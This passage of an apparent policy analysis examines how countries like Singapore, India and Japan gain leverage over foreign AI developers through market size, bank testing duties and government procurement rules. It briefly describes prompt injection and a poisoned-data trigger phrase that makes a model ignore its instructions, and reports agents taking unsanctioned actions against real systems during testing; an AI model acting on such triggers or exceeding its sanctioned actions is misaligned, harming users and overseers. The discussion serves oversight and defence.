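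| Share of revenue | Revenue a year | Profit a year at 15% | Profit a year at 42% | Most the developer would pay to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $400 million | $60 million | $168 million | $18–50 million |
| 2% | $1.6 billion | $240 million | $672 million | $72–202 million |
| 5% | $4 billion | $600 million | $1.68 billion | $180–504 million |

Singapore, at about 0.5 percent of a developer's revenue, could get the $15 million documentation package from the earlier example but not the new safeguard, which cost $200 million including the expected cost of copying. India, at 1 to 2.5 percent, could get the documentation easily and the safeguard only on favourable assumptions. A 5 percent share would probably be enough for the safeguard. Anthropic's five largest customers average the same share, together supplying about a quarter of its revenue.

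A worldwide delay costs much more for a company this size. Anthropic's annualized sales rose by about $15 billion between July and October 2026. Suppose that holding back a new model for three months halved that growth. By the end of the delay, annualized sales would be $7.5 billion lower than they would otherwise have been, and the company would have lost about $400 million in profit at the 42 percent margin. If customers had moved to a rival and sales stayed that much lower for another year, the loss would reach about $3.5 billion. India could not obtain such a delay by threatening a ban that had a one-in-ten chance of happening, and if the loss were $3.5 billion, even a certain ban would not be enough.

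Some evidence supports the lower figure. Anthropic shut off its two strongest models everywhere for almost three weeks in June 2026, after an American export-control order, and its revenue still grew by 47 percent in the following quarter. But customers knew the company was trying to restore the models, and may have been more patient than they would be with a delay that could recur at every launch.

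If a rule for banks and ministries put only a fifth of the developer's sales in Singapore at risk, the developer would pay at most $4 million to $10 million to comply. It would refuse the $15 million package, though it might still adapt a report written for Europe at a cost of $200,000.

A country's leverage over a developer depends as much on the state of the computing market as on the country's size. When capacity is scarce, a developer that loses customers can drop its most expensive short-term rentals, so it loses less than 42 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales. In a slump, it would lose almost the whole dollar, because it would still be paying for idle computers. Anthropic's long contracts require minimum payments whether or not it uses the computers, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Small states would therefore have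 more leverage in a slump than in a boom.

Developers consider more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its charter requires it to weigh shareholders' interests against the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. It also gives up revenue for commercial reasons. It estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, more than Singapore would pay in a year at a 0.5 percent share. A developer that already wants a safeguard might add it at the request of a very small country, but that country's market would have had little to do with the decision.

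### Whether growth makes India worth more

India's supporters can reply that present revenue is the wrong measure. OpenAI expects its total revenue to exceed $280 billion in 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*), and no company with that ambition wants to abandon its second-largest group of users. OpenAI has also given Indians a paid plan for free and, as part of its programme for India, announced offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru in addition to the one in New Delhi. These investments make sense only if the company expects later profits.

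But India has to grow faster than the rest of the business to become a larger share of it. Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in January 2026 that India had grown 2.5 times in twelve months, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI places India at the centre of its AI push* (2026). Sacra estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tripled over 2025, from $6 billion to $20 billion. India therefore grew more slowly than the company's sales.

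Advertising could narrow the gap, because it earns money from people who will never subscribe. OpenAI has announced self-service advertising in India (*Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*). If India has 300 million weekly users in 2030, each would have to bring in about $47 a year from advertising, subscriptions and business use combined to supply 5 percent of $280 billion. That is about three times the roughly $16 per weekly user that OpenAI earned worldwide in 2025, based on the revenue of $13.07 billion given in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. At $10 each, Indian users would supply about 1 percent.

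Many of the new users may also be poorer than the present ones. Business Today's *India's AI growth story has a gap* (2026) reports OpenAI data showing that big cities dominate Indian use. Expansion into smaller towns would add users faster than revenue, unless businesses there adopted the models too.

A developer that refuses today might also still earn its profit in 2030, because the government could lift the ban or the company could settle after a year. At a discount rate of 15 percent, $1 billion of Indian profit expected in 2030 is worth about $570 million four years earlier. If a ban imposed now had a one-in-four chance of still keeping the developer out in 2030, this would add about $140 million to the profit at stake. With a one-in-ten chance of a ban in the first place, it would add only $14 million to what the developer would pay. The figure would be higher if a rival could use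 the developer's absence to win customers permanently, which is presumably why OpenAI is eager to sign them up early.

Growth in a developer's sales helps India most with demands that have a fixed cost. A safeguard that takes $200 million of engineering work doesn't become ten times as expensive when sales grow tenfold, so revenue from India could eventually cover it even if India's share of sales stayed the same. The cost of a worldwide delay rises with the developer's sales, so India gains leverage over a delay only if its share rises too.

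## Testing duties on domestic deployers

A government can put pressure on a foreign developer without threatening a ban by making local companies responsible for the models they buy. Suppose a regulator requires banks to test every AI system before customers use it and to keep the results. A bank testing a foreign model will soon face questions it can't answer, such as what data the developer used, which dangerous abilities it tested for, and whether the model will behave the same way next month.

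The bank may then ask the developer for test results, deeper access to the model, notice before the model changes, or the right to send in an auditor. If the developer agrees, they write this into their contract as a flow-down clause, which passes the bank's regulatory duty on to the developer as a contractual duty to the bank.

Most customers can expect only a published report on the model, some security certificates and the usual terms of service. A large customer, such as a bank, may be able to negotiate more. If the developer refuses, the bank can switch to another model, give this one a narrower job, or use it as planned and record that it accepts the risk. The developer loses the whole account if the bank switches and some revenue if the bank narrows the model's job, but nothing if the bank only records the risk.

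### Singapore's voluntary tests

Singapore gives deployers a lot of help with testing but, outside finance, rarely requires them to do it. In 2022 its telecoms and media regulator released AI Verify, a framework that combines a checklist of company procedures with software for technical tests. Companies apply it to their own systems, and a completed report does not certify that a system is safe. Schwab and colleagues note that AI Verify is one of very few government toolkits to name specific technical attacks. Its 2025 version also covers the risk that a model helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same researchers count no other provision outside the EU that calls for model developers to assess that risk.

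The draft of Singapore's 2026 Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications, published for comment in 2025, covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data, and prompts written to defeat the safeguards. A firm tests its finished application, including its own documents and filters, so a good result may be due as much to the filters as to the underlying language model.

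Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI proposes a baseline set of required safety tests and, eventually, a way to accredit testers, but none of this is binding. The only firm commitment that Schwab and colleagues found is the government's undertaking, in its 2023 national strategy, to test frontier models itself. The government may go further. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that it is now studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

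Hacker and colleagues recommend that states provide public testing tools like these because they help businesses follow the rules at limited cost. But a firm that can cheaply test an application itself has less reason to ask the developer for anything.

### The Monetary Authority's guidelines

Banks face firmer expectations from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. MAS published draft guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and every form of AI. Ignoring MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can count it against a firm when judging how well the firm manages risk.

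*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the guidelines take effect in two stages. The first, from October 2027, covers oversight and risk-management systems, and the second, from October 2028, covers staff capability and controls over an AI system's whole life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft included third-party AI among the life-cycle controls, according to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The expectations most likely to reach a foreign developer therefore probably start in 2028, two years after publication. The draft had proposed a single twelve-month transition period.

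Under the draft, firms needed controls over outside AI that were adequate for the risk of each use. MAS expected careful checks on suppliers, contractual protections, contingency plans and continuing oversight, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, another law firm's summary. MAS also applied its existing outsourcing rules to third-party AI, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary publisher. Firms were also responsible for open-source models, even when there was no supplier to make demands of.

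The draft suggested that if a supplier disclosed too little, the bank could fill the gap with tests of its own, which it called "compensatory testing". This considerably weakens the state's influence over developers, because a developer that withholds its test results loses the sale only if the bank decides that its own tests are not good enough. The bank has a reason to accept them, since it wants to launch its product.

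CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the final guidelines will make financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they receive or deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 about AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than chatbots.

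Singapore's banks have also helped produce the practical guidance. MAS developed a risk-management toolkit with 24 banks, insurers and other firms, and published it in March 2026. Four days later, the Association of Banks in Singapore issued a handbook on guardrails for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

### India, the Emirates and the wider count

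India's AI Governance Guidelines are voluntary, like AI Verify, and cover compliance over a system's life cycle. They also call for human approval of critical actions that an AI system would otherwise take by itself, and for tests of whether people can stop or override the system. A committee on AI in finance, known as FREE-AI, proposed adversarial testing and independent audits, but Schwab and colleagues still classed its report as a proposal in mid-2026.

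The Reserve Bank of India moved closer to Singapore's position on 3 December 2026, when it issued guidance on the models that banks and other lenders use. Firms remain accountable for models from outside providers and should arrange independent validation even if the provider has supplied a certificate or its own validation, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. A bank will have to ask the developer for any information the validator needs that only the developer holds, but if tests on the bank's own data are enough, the developer may never hear about the validation.

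The United Arab Emirates makes the more direct demand, as its central bank's 2026 guidance for licensed financial firms requires qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of third-party AI providers every year. Schwab and colleagues describe this as ordinary supplier supervision that now covers AI because banks buy it. The review concerns security, so a developer could pass it even if its model gives customers bad advice.

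Across their twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating and verifying AI, in sixteen of the jurisdictions.

| Kind of provision | Number of the 136 |
|---|---|
| Allows self-assessment | 90 |
| Falls on a deployer | 43 |
| Falls on a provider | 40 |
| Gives the evaluation to a national authority | 30 |
| Allows an independent third party | 30 |
| Sits in binding law | 6 |

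The categories overlap because one provision can offer a choice between self-assessment and an outside tester. Slightly more of the provisions apply to deployers than to providers, and this route depends on duties for deployers. But among the binding provisions that Schwab and colleagues describe, only a Brazilian judicial resolution clearly applies to deployers. It requires audits of the impact assessments for AI in courts.

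The great majority of provisions also name a kind of test without giving a benchmark, a threshold or a definition of failure. Safety testing is the most common requirement, appearing in twenty-one provisions. A bank cannot easily insist on a result that its regulator has not specified, so the developer can send the results of whichever tests it has already run, and the bank can file them.

Only two provisions in the collection call for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for instance in making a weapon. They are in the EU's Code of Practice and the British AI Security Institute's approach to evaluations. A local rule is unlikely to lead any deployer to ask a developer for such a test.

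### What banks got from cloud companies

Banks have made similar demands of large foreign technology companies before. When banks began moving their records to the cloud, supervisors worried about losing the ability to inspect those records. In its 2016 outsourcing guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore told firms to include contract clauses letting both them and the regulator audit the supplier. In 2019 the European Banking Authority told banks to secure full access and unrestricted audit rights whenever they outsourced a critical or important function.

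Ordinary cloud contracts gave every customer the same terms, and the only audit reports customers got were ones the cloud company had commissioned. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now offer financial firms special terms that give them and their regulators rights to information, access and audit. A fairly small country could start this process. In 2013 the Dutch central bank allowed Dutch banks to use Amazon's cloud, after Amazon had accepted the central bank's right to examine the service.

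Singapore's Association of Banks also wrote its own set of controls for the industry's suppliers, and an outside auditor checks each supplier against them. Amazon obtained an audit report for its Singapore data centres in 2019, and Microsoft and Google have them too. The companies wanted the banks' business, and C, the cost of complying, was small because they already had most of the controls in place.

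The new rights belong only to regulated financial firms and their supervisors, so a Singapore retailer that rents the same servers has no right to inspect them. Small banks gain less than large ones because auditing a global cloud company takes specialists and money. European banks and insurers responded by forming a group that audits cloud companies jointly. The European Banking Authority accepts these pooled audits and, within limits, certificates from third parties.

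The cloud companies mainly changed what they let banks see. Some audits must have led to repairs, which help every customer when the system is shared, but the contracts did not require the companies to change their products. The EU has since added direct supervision. In November 2025, European authorities named nineteen critical technology suppliers, including the three large cloud companies, and can now examine them without going through a bank's contract.

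Developers could copy the cloud companies' paperwork quite cheaply. It is harder to decide what an auditor should check. An auditor visiting a data centre can establish who holds the encryption keys and whether the backups work. An auditor of a language model would have to judge whether the developer tested for the right dangers and whether the results were good enough, and few regulators have written down criteria for either judgement.

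Responsibility is also harder to divide for an AI model than for cloud services. A cloud company is responsible for the buildings and machines, and the bank for the data and software it puts on them. When an AI assistant misstates a fee, the cause could be the model, an outdated document or the bank's instructions, and is often a mixture. If the bank buys the model through a cloud platform, its audit rights may cover the platform's data centres but not the developer's training records.

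### A Singapore bank and its customer assistant

A bank in Singapore might rent a model from an American developer to build an assistant that answers questions about accounts, fees and lost cards. The bank might connect the model to its own documents and let it block a card but not move money.

Following MAS's draft, the bank enters the assistant in its inventory of AI systems. It then rates the assistant's risk before and after adding controls, based on the harm a failure could do, the system's complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. It tests the assistant, has someone independent review it before launch, and monitors it afterwards.

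The bank runs 3,000 realistic conversations in the languages its customers use and finds 24 wrong answers about fees. It removes some outdated documents, makes the assistant quote the current price list, and runs 3,000 new conversations without an error. At a 95 percent confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent, which would mean up to 1,000 wrong answers in a million conversations a month. But the bank has found and fixed the problem without the developer's help.

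It can also try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, such as a document a customer uploads. Techgoondu (2025), a Singapore technology site, lists this among the risks in MAS's draft, along with data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data, and leaks of customer data to outside AI tools.

The bank's tests are unlikely to reveal poisoned training data. Suppose a planted phrase makes the model ignore its instructions, and the phrase appears by chance in one in ten million conversations. A test of 3,000 conversations has a 0.03 percent chance of including it, while an attacker who knows the phrase can type it at any time. The bank can still limit the damage by letting the assistant open only the records of the customer who has logged in, so that the attacker can't use it to read anyone else's.

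Testing a bank's AI assistant won't reveal every danger of the model behind it. The assistant refuses questions about viruses because the bank has restricted it to banking, so it passes any test on the subject. The same model may help with a biological weapon in another product without that restriction. Schwab and colleagues point out that nobody can see such capabilities from a single application, because the model serves so many purposes.

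In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people while the institute was testing their capabilities. A bank whose assistant can only look up fees and block cards would have little chance to observe anything similar.

| Risk | What the bank's tests can show | What the bank would need from the developer |
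|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about fees | The error rate on the bank's own questions | Notice before the model changes |
| Prompt injection | Whether the attacks the bank tries succeed | Results of attacks the developer has tried |
| Leaks of customer data | Whether the assistant reveals other customers' records | How the developer stores and uses conversations |
| Poisoned training data | Very little, unless a test happens to trigger the behaviour | Where the data came from and how the developer screened it |
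| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Whether the bank's restrictions hold | What the model can do without restrictions |

Any of these results can go out of date. If the developer replaces the model in March, the bank's February tests won't cover the system its customers are using. Financial firms told MAS that suppliers often change AI products without notice. The bank could insist on a fixed version of the model, but it would have to test again when the developer retired that version.

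So the bank asks the developer for notice of changes and for an auditor's access to the training and testing records. Suppose the bank pays $5 million a year. At the 42 percent margin used for Anthropic earlier, the developer would earn $6.3 million in profit over three years. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the bank will leave after a refusal, its expected loss from refusing is $630,000. It would therefore agree to a notice clause that costs $150,000 over the three years but refuse an audit that costs $2 million.

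Twenty banks of the same size could have more leverage if they asked for one shared audit, because the developer would lose $126 million in profit if they all stopped buying from it. The developer might doubt that a whole industry would leave, but even a 2 percent chance means an expected loss of about $2.5 million. That is enough to cover the audit, with a little left for the expected cost of similar requests from abroad. This calculation assumes that the audit costs only staff time and fees. A developer that feared for its trade secrets would put the cost much higher.

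If the developer refuses, the bank will probably keep the model. It could hire a competitor, but it would have to repeat its tests, and the competitor may offer the same standard pack. Restricting the assistant to general questions would be cheaper. This would protect the bank's customers but leave the model unchanged. If MAS is satisfied, the bank has no further reason to argue with the developer.

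### Whether deployers press for safer models

Hacker and colleagues predict that deployers will want developers regulated, both to get safer products and to share liability. The financial industry's reply to MAS's draft is a fair test of this prediction, because it shows what a group of deployers asked for when a regulator proposed to make them responsible for other companies' models.

The reply came from the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body with about 150 members, including banks, asset managers and law firms. ASIFMA (2026) supports the prediction about liability. The association wanted providers to remain accountable for the parts of a system they control, and asked for talks on how to divide responsibility between providers and deployers. It also wanted clearer expectations about the assurances suppliers should give, such as attestations and certificates.

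ASIFMA did not ask MAS to make developers test for particular dangers or meet a higher safety standard. It pointed out that firms can see little of the data used to train third-party models, and asked MAS to take this into account when setting expectations for firms. A deployer that wanted to press developers could have used the same fact to argue for compulsory disclosure.

The association also tried to narrow its members' duties. Most of its members wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that a firm buys, and not AI that a supplier uses to deliver another service. The association asked MAS to explain when a supplier's disclosures are so "inadequate" that a bank has to run compensatory tests. It also argued that risk comes from how a firm uses AI and not from the model itself. If regulators accepted that, a bank could address most risks by changing how it uses a model, and would seldom need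 a different one.

One request did concern developers. ASIFMA asked MAS to focus the notification rules on general-purpose providers that contract directly with a bank, and gave ChatGPT as an example. Banks would then not have to chase every supplier that adds a small AI feature, and the rules would still cover the companies whose changes affect the most products. A bank notified of a new version would have little control over the change, but it could test the version before using it.

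ASIFMA's letter is weaker evidence against Hacker and colleagues than it looks. MAS had asked about duties on financial firms and does not license AI developers, so asking for rules on developers would have been somewhat out of place. Trade bodies also tend to argue for lighter duties on their members, whatever those members do in private negotiations. Banks' contracts with developers would be better evidence, but they are rarely public.

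The theory has an internal tension because Hacker and colleagues want states to prevent concentration among deployers, but small firms have little bargaining power. A start-up that spends $20,000 a year on a model will get the standard pack no matter how strictly its government regulates it, while a large bank might get a meeting with the developer's lawyers.

Joint demands could make up for some of this. The 24 firms that worked with MAS on the toolkit have already agreed on common guidance for managing AI, and they could send developers a single list of questions. A developer would have to prepare only one set of answers, and the others' business would back each firm's request. The firms would still have to ask for more than what protects them from their own regulator, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests that none of them needs in order to launch a chatbot.

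## Conditions on government purchasing

Ministries, hospitals and schools buy AI, so a government can also make demands of developers as a customer. Purchasing conditions usually need no new statute, because a buyer can decide what to pay for and a developer that dislikes the terms is free not to bid.

### From tender to renewal

Suppose a tax office wants an AI assistant that drafts replies to taxpayers. It publishes a tender in which bidders must name the model they will use, provide test results and promise to give notice before the model changes. A bidder that can't meet a compulsory requirement is disqualified, but if the requirement only earns points, a bidder can make up for a missing test report with a lower price.

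The winning supplier's promises become terms of the contract. If the supplier breaks one, the tax office can withhold payment, claim damages or end the contract without showing that anyone broke a law. But the supplier is often a local software firm or a cloud company, which can safely promise only what the developer has promised it, so it needs the same flow-down clauses as a bank does.

Conditions are easiest to win before the first contract is signed. The tax office can add conditions it left out when the contract comes up for renewal, but by then its staff have built their work around the assistant, and the supplier knows that switching suppliers would be expensive.

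Parliament doesn't have to vote for such a condition, but a minister can drop one just as easily in exchange for a lower price.

### Evidence and domestic preference

Some conditions require suppliers to produce evidence, such as security test results, while others favour domestic suppliers. A ministry that asks every bidder for test results gives foreign developers a reason to run the tests. If it reserves the contract for local models, foreign developers have no reason to change anything, because they can't win the contract.

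In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns governments against steering their purchases towards national champions. He expects these companies to stay behind the frontier, so propping them up with guaranteed orders would leave a government's own institutions with worse tools. His example is French civil servants who spend the first minutes of a meeting trying to log in to a French substitute for Zoom, then give up and telephone.

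Leicht would rather see governments negotiate framework agreements with the major developers. Such an agreement would cover the government's own direct supply and set guarantees and conditions for developers' contracts with private firms. He mainly worries about price rises, rationing and loss of access, but a government could use the same agreement to secure evidence conditions for firms too small to negotiate them.

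A domestic supplier can still help a government bargain with foreign ones. Leicht suggests that European allies might keep a company like Mistral as a shared fallback in case they lose access to American models. That would make a threat to leave American suppliers more believable, provided the fallback is good enough for most office work.

### Japan's check sheets

Japan sets particularly detailed evidence conditions in the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), a guideline on how ministries should buy and use generative AI. Its second version took effect on 1 September 2026. The guideline binds officials but places no direct duty on suppliers, so officials have to secure suppliers' cooperation through the tender, the contract and their supervision of the work. It exempts systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information, and it is optional for local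 governments.

Each Japanese ministry has a chief AI officer who decides whether a project is high-risk. The decision depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do, who will use the system, and whether an official checks its output first. A program that answers emails without a human check counts as high-risk even if only one ministry uses it. The ministry reports high-risk projects to an advisory board that includes Japan's AI Safety Institute, but the chief AI officer makes the final decision on the level of risk.

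The procurement check sheet contains 33 requirements. Twenty apply in principle to every purchase, seven apply only in certain circumstances, such as when the public will use the system, and six are optional and can earn a bidder extra points. The following requirements are typical.

| Requirement | Status | Who could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the model and its version | Basic | The reseller, if the developer labels its versions |
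| Restrict harmful output | Basic | The reseller, with its own filters |
| Reduce the risks of a major model update | Basic | The reseller, if it gets notice from the developer |
| Make it practical to change suppliers | Basic | The reseller |
| Protect intellectual property in training | Applies if the project trains a model | Whoever does the training |
| Suit Japanese language and culture | Optional | The developer or the reseller |

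The sheet comes with examples of suitable evidence. To show that a system restricts harmful output, a supplier can enter test prompts about cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and demonstrate that the system refuses or reveals nothing dangerous. The supplier may propose another method. In either case the test covers the finished system, so a reseller could pass by adding a filter to a model that would answer the same prompts elsewhere.

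Officials must also obtain information about the model, the system's design and its main performance figures. They should try to learn how the developer trained the model and on what data, but only "within a reasonable range". A developer that considers its training data a trade secret can easily call the request unreasonable, and the ministry can still buy the system.

A second check sheet lists nine matters for the contract to cover. Most concern who may use or own the prompts, the answers and anything derived from them. The rest would commit the supplier to limiting the damage from a failure, finding the cause, accepting an audit if necessary and handing over relevant data within reason, which might include training data and algorithms. A reseller can't hand over the developer's training data unless its own contract gives it access.

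The Digital Agency also accepts that a supplier may be unable to promise a level of accuracy that depends on an underlying model. In that case, it recommends a contract for technical help in improving the system. This is realistic, but such a contract doesn't oblige the developer to make the model more accurate.

Before release, officials have to test the system with scenarios based on its intended use. Suggested methods include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, and independent tests inside and outside the organisation. After a major update to the model or extensive further training, officials must check the system again before users get the new version. They check quality, bias, security and running costs, though they may consider the system's purpose and the expense.

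Re-testing solves the Singapore bank's problem of out-of-date tests, but only if the old version stays available until the new tests are finished. Suppose the tests take six weeks and the developer retires the old version four weeks after announcing the new one. The ministry would have to use an untested system or go two weeks without one. It could avoid this by securing a longer notice period in the contract or by keeping a second model ready.

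The check sheet encourages the second solution. Hamamoto (2026), in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, points out that suppliers must make it easy to switch to a competitor, while offering a choice of several models only earns them points. Suppliers can meet the basic requirement with an adapter, a layer of software that lets engineers replace one model with another without rebuilding the rest of the system. A ministry with a working adapter can more credibly threaten to change supplier, so this requirement strengthens its position on all the others.

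Ministries can avoid the conditions in several ways. They can use a service on its standard terms, although they should then keep confidential information out of it and consider negotiating a contract if those terms don't meet their needs. They can also drop requirements that would be excessive for a small trial. For confidential work they should normally choose a cloud service from an approved list, but the list's assessors register the cloud platform, and models sold through it don't need separate registration. An American developer can therefore supply a ministry through a cloud company without being assessed itself.

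Japan also favours domestic suppliers. Under the guideline, officials should give credit to digital start-ups when they assess bids, partly to build up Japanese AI companies. In a separate trial, the Digital Agency has chosen seven Japanese language models for its own AI platform and plans to pay for the best of them in the 2027 financial year, according to *Japan's Digital Agency Selects 7 Domestic LLMs for Government AI Platform*. The stated aim is stable demand for domestic AI. If these orders replace purchases from foreign developers, Japan will have less business to offer those developers in return for their test results.

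### New South Wales, Dubai, Singapore and India

Since March 2022, the Australian state of New South Wales has required its agencies to assess their own AI projects, under what is now called the AI Assessment Framework. Staff answer questions about community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency and accountability, and send the riskiest projects to a review committee. The questions are the same whether an agency buys or builds its system, so an agency that buys one may need information from the supplier. The developer learns of the assessment only if the agency needs help to complete it.

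Dubai's government bodies are supposed to award AI contracts only to companies that hold the Dubai AI Seal, a certification launched in 2025. Companies need a Dubai business licence to apply for the seal, which ranks them in tiers based on factors such as their AI activities, staff and contribution to the local economy. This gives a foreign developer a good reason to open an office in Dubai or work through a company that has one, but little reason to test a model for dangerous capabilities, because the certifiers assess the company rather than its models.

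Singapore has used purchasing to get evidence of security from cloud companies, which had to be certified under a multi-tier national standard for cloud security to qualify for the government's bulk tenders. The government could similarly require every AI bidder to submit a completed AI Verify report, which would make a voluntary test a condition of sale without a new law. For now, Singapore relies more on its own engineers. GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, has developed tools that test AI applications and filter their inputs and outputs, so ministries can make a product safer without asking the developer to change it.

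India also has strict conditions for cloud suppliers. To join the government's approved list, a company has to pass an official audit and keep government data in India. These rules apply to the data centre but don't set requirements for the AI model.

India also has a strong domestic preference. Under its "Make in India" purchasing order, a supplier whose product has at least 50 percent local content, and whose bid is within 20 percent of the lowest, can win part or all of many contracts by matching the lowest price. For most purchases below 2 billion rupees (a little over $20 million), ministries don't invite global tenders. A foreign developer can still sell through an Indian partner, but its easiest way to improve the bid is to move more of the work to India, which would raise the local content, whereas more safety testing wouldn't.

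### What a government's business is worth

Governments spend little on AI compared with what frontier developers earn. Singapore's government planned to spend about S$3.3 billion on all its information technology in the 2024 financial year. If one developer received 2 percent of that, it would earn about $50 million a year, equal to 0.06 percent of Anthropic's sales. The IndiaAI Mission has a larger AI budget, about $250 million a year over five years, but much of it pays for computing capacity, start-ups and training, and little goes to foreign models.

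However, a threat to stop buying is more believable than a threat to ban, because a ministry that changes supplier mostly inconveniences itself. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Singapore's government will buy from a rival if the developer refuses a condition. At the 42 percent margin used earlier, three years of these sales would earn $63 million in profit, so refusing would cost the developer $31.5 million on average. The threat of a national ban was worth at most about $50 million. Government purchases, an eighth of Singapore's estimated market, can therefore provide more than half as much leverage as threatening a national ban.

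That would pay for the $15 million documentation package but not for the $200 million safeguard. It also assumes the government negotiates as one customer. If forty agencies buy separately, each has little to offer the developer.

Developers sometimes give governments their products for almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to American federal agencies for one dollar per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price, and Google charged 47 cents. Such offers save taxpayers money and can let officials skip a full tender, in which they would normally set their conditions.

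A discount also reduces what the developer has to lose. Suppose a ministry has 100,000 staff and the list price is $20 a month per person. If the ministry paid for three years, the developer's profit would be about $30 million. If the first year were free, the developer would still have to pay for the computing, and its profit over the three years would fall to about $6 million. If refusing a condition carried a one-in-two chance of losing the deal, the developer would spend up to $15 million to meet it on the paid contract and only $3 million on the discounted one.

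After the free year, the remaining two years are worth $20 million to the developer. But by then the staff have learned to use the product and connected it to their files. If the developer thinks the chance of losing the paid years has fallen to one in ten, it will spend no more than $2 million to meet a new condition. A government that accepts a free year should therefore agree the conditions for the paid years before the free year starts.

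Japan has partly closed this gap. Its officials need permission to use a public AI service at work, even if they put no confidential information into it. For services such as DeepSeek, a Chinese model, they must also consult the national cybersecurity office, whether or not the ministry pays for the service. These rules protect the ministry, but they don't restore the bargaining power it loses when it pays nothing.

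### The Netherlands and Microsoft

The Dutch government has shown that a mid-sized buyer can get a very large technology company to change its product. The case concerned office software and personal data, but a government would take the same steps with an AI developer.

Dutch ministries deal with Microsoft through one office, SLM Microsoft Rijk, in the Ministry of Justice and Security. It negotiated for about 300,000 workstations, according to *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* by Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy. SLM Microsoft Rijk hired the consultancy in 2018 to study the data that Microsoft collected about people's use of Office.

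The consultants found that Office sent many kinds of personal data to Microsoft's servers even when a ministry had installed it on its own computers. System administrators could not stop or inspect the transmissions. Privacy Company's *The Hague Forum for Cloud Contracting* recounts that Microsoft also reserved the right to change what it collected and to use the data for its own purposes. The ministry decided it could no longer accept this and used the findings to negotiate.

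By the middle of 2019, the government had new contract terms that barred Microsoft from using the diagnostic data to recommend products the customer had not bought or used. The government gained audit rights and committed to an independent audit every year, according to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software*. Microsoft had also changed the software to reduce the risks and begun publishing full documentation of the diagnostic data.

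According to a memo on the negotiations by SLM Microsoft Rijk, the technical changes had become available to all of Microsoft's Enterprise customers worldwide, but the additional agreements covered only Dutch ministries and the public bodies attached to them. A hospital in Singapore with an Enterprise licence, for example, would have got the improved software but no right to audit Microsoft.

Some of the legal terms later spread to other customers. In November 2019, Microsoft announced better privacy terms for all its business customers, including small firms, and acknowledged basing them partly on the Dutch terms, as Privacy Company's *Microsoft improves privacy terms for Office for all organisations* (2019) reports. The new terms took effect in January 2020. According to Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps*, they were explicitly not equal to the Dutch terms.

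| Change | Who received it |
|---|---|
| Technical changes to Office | Enterprise customers worldwide |
| Documentation of diagnostic data | Anyone, since Microsoft published it |
| Negotiated audit rights | Dutch central government and affiliated bodies |
| The privacy terms of January 2020 | Business and Enterprise customers worldwide, in a different form from the Dutch terms |

The Dutch contract was too small to explain the result. If each workstation brought in $20 a month, the government would have paid $72 million a year, or about 0.06 percent of Microsoft's 2019 revenue. Singapore's government might account for the same share of Anthropic's revenue.

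European law explains more of why Microsoft settled. Under the EU's data protection rules, the ministry was itself responsible for its employees' data, so it would have had trouble continuing as before. The Dutch privacy regulator had already investigated Windows 10 in 2017. Microsoft also had to expect every other EU government to discover the same problem. Settling with a well-prepared customer gave it a solution it could offer the others.

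Microsoft could also extend the change to other countries at little expense, because it sells the same Office everywhere and a separate Dutch version would have needed its own maintenance. Each customer who uses an audit right adds to Microsoft's costs, so the company had a reason to limit that right to the Netherlands.

The central office also mattered because it could pay for a technical investigation that few ministries would have commissioned alone. It published the results, which other customers could use in their own negotiations. Privacy Company did this work for the ministry, so its account of what the negotiations achieved is not neutral. But Microsoft confirmed the Dutch influence on the global terms in its own announcement.

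The Dutch used the same method with Google. After an assessment found high privacy risks in Google's office software, Google agreed with the government and the education sector in 2021 to make changes. It later gave Dutch schools a mode for Chromebook laptops in which Google handles much of the data only on their instructions.

In December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, advised its members not to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built largely on OpenAI's models. Microsoft made changes, and in September 2025 SURF lowered its risk ratings while still urging caution. The dispute was mostly about how Microsoft stored data and explained the product. A university that wanted OpenAI to train its models differently would have had no equivalent of data protection law to support its demand.

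### The Pentagon and Anthropic

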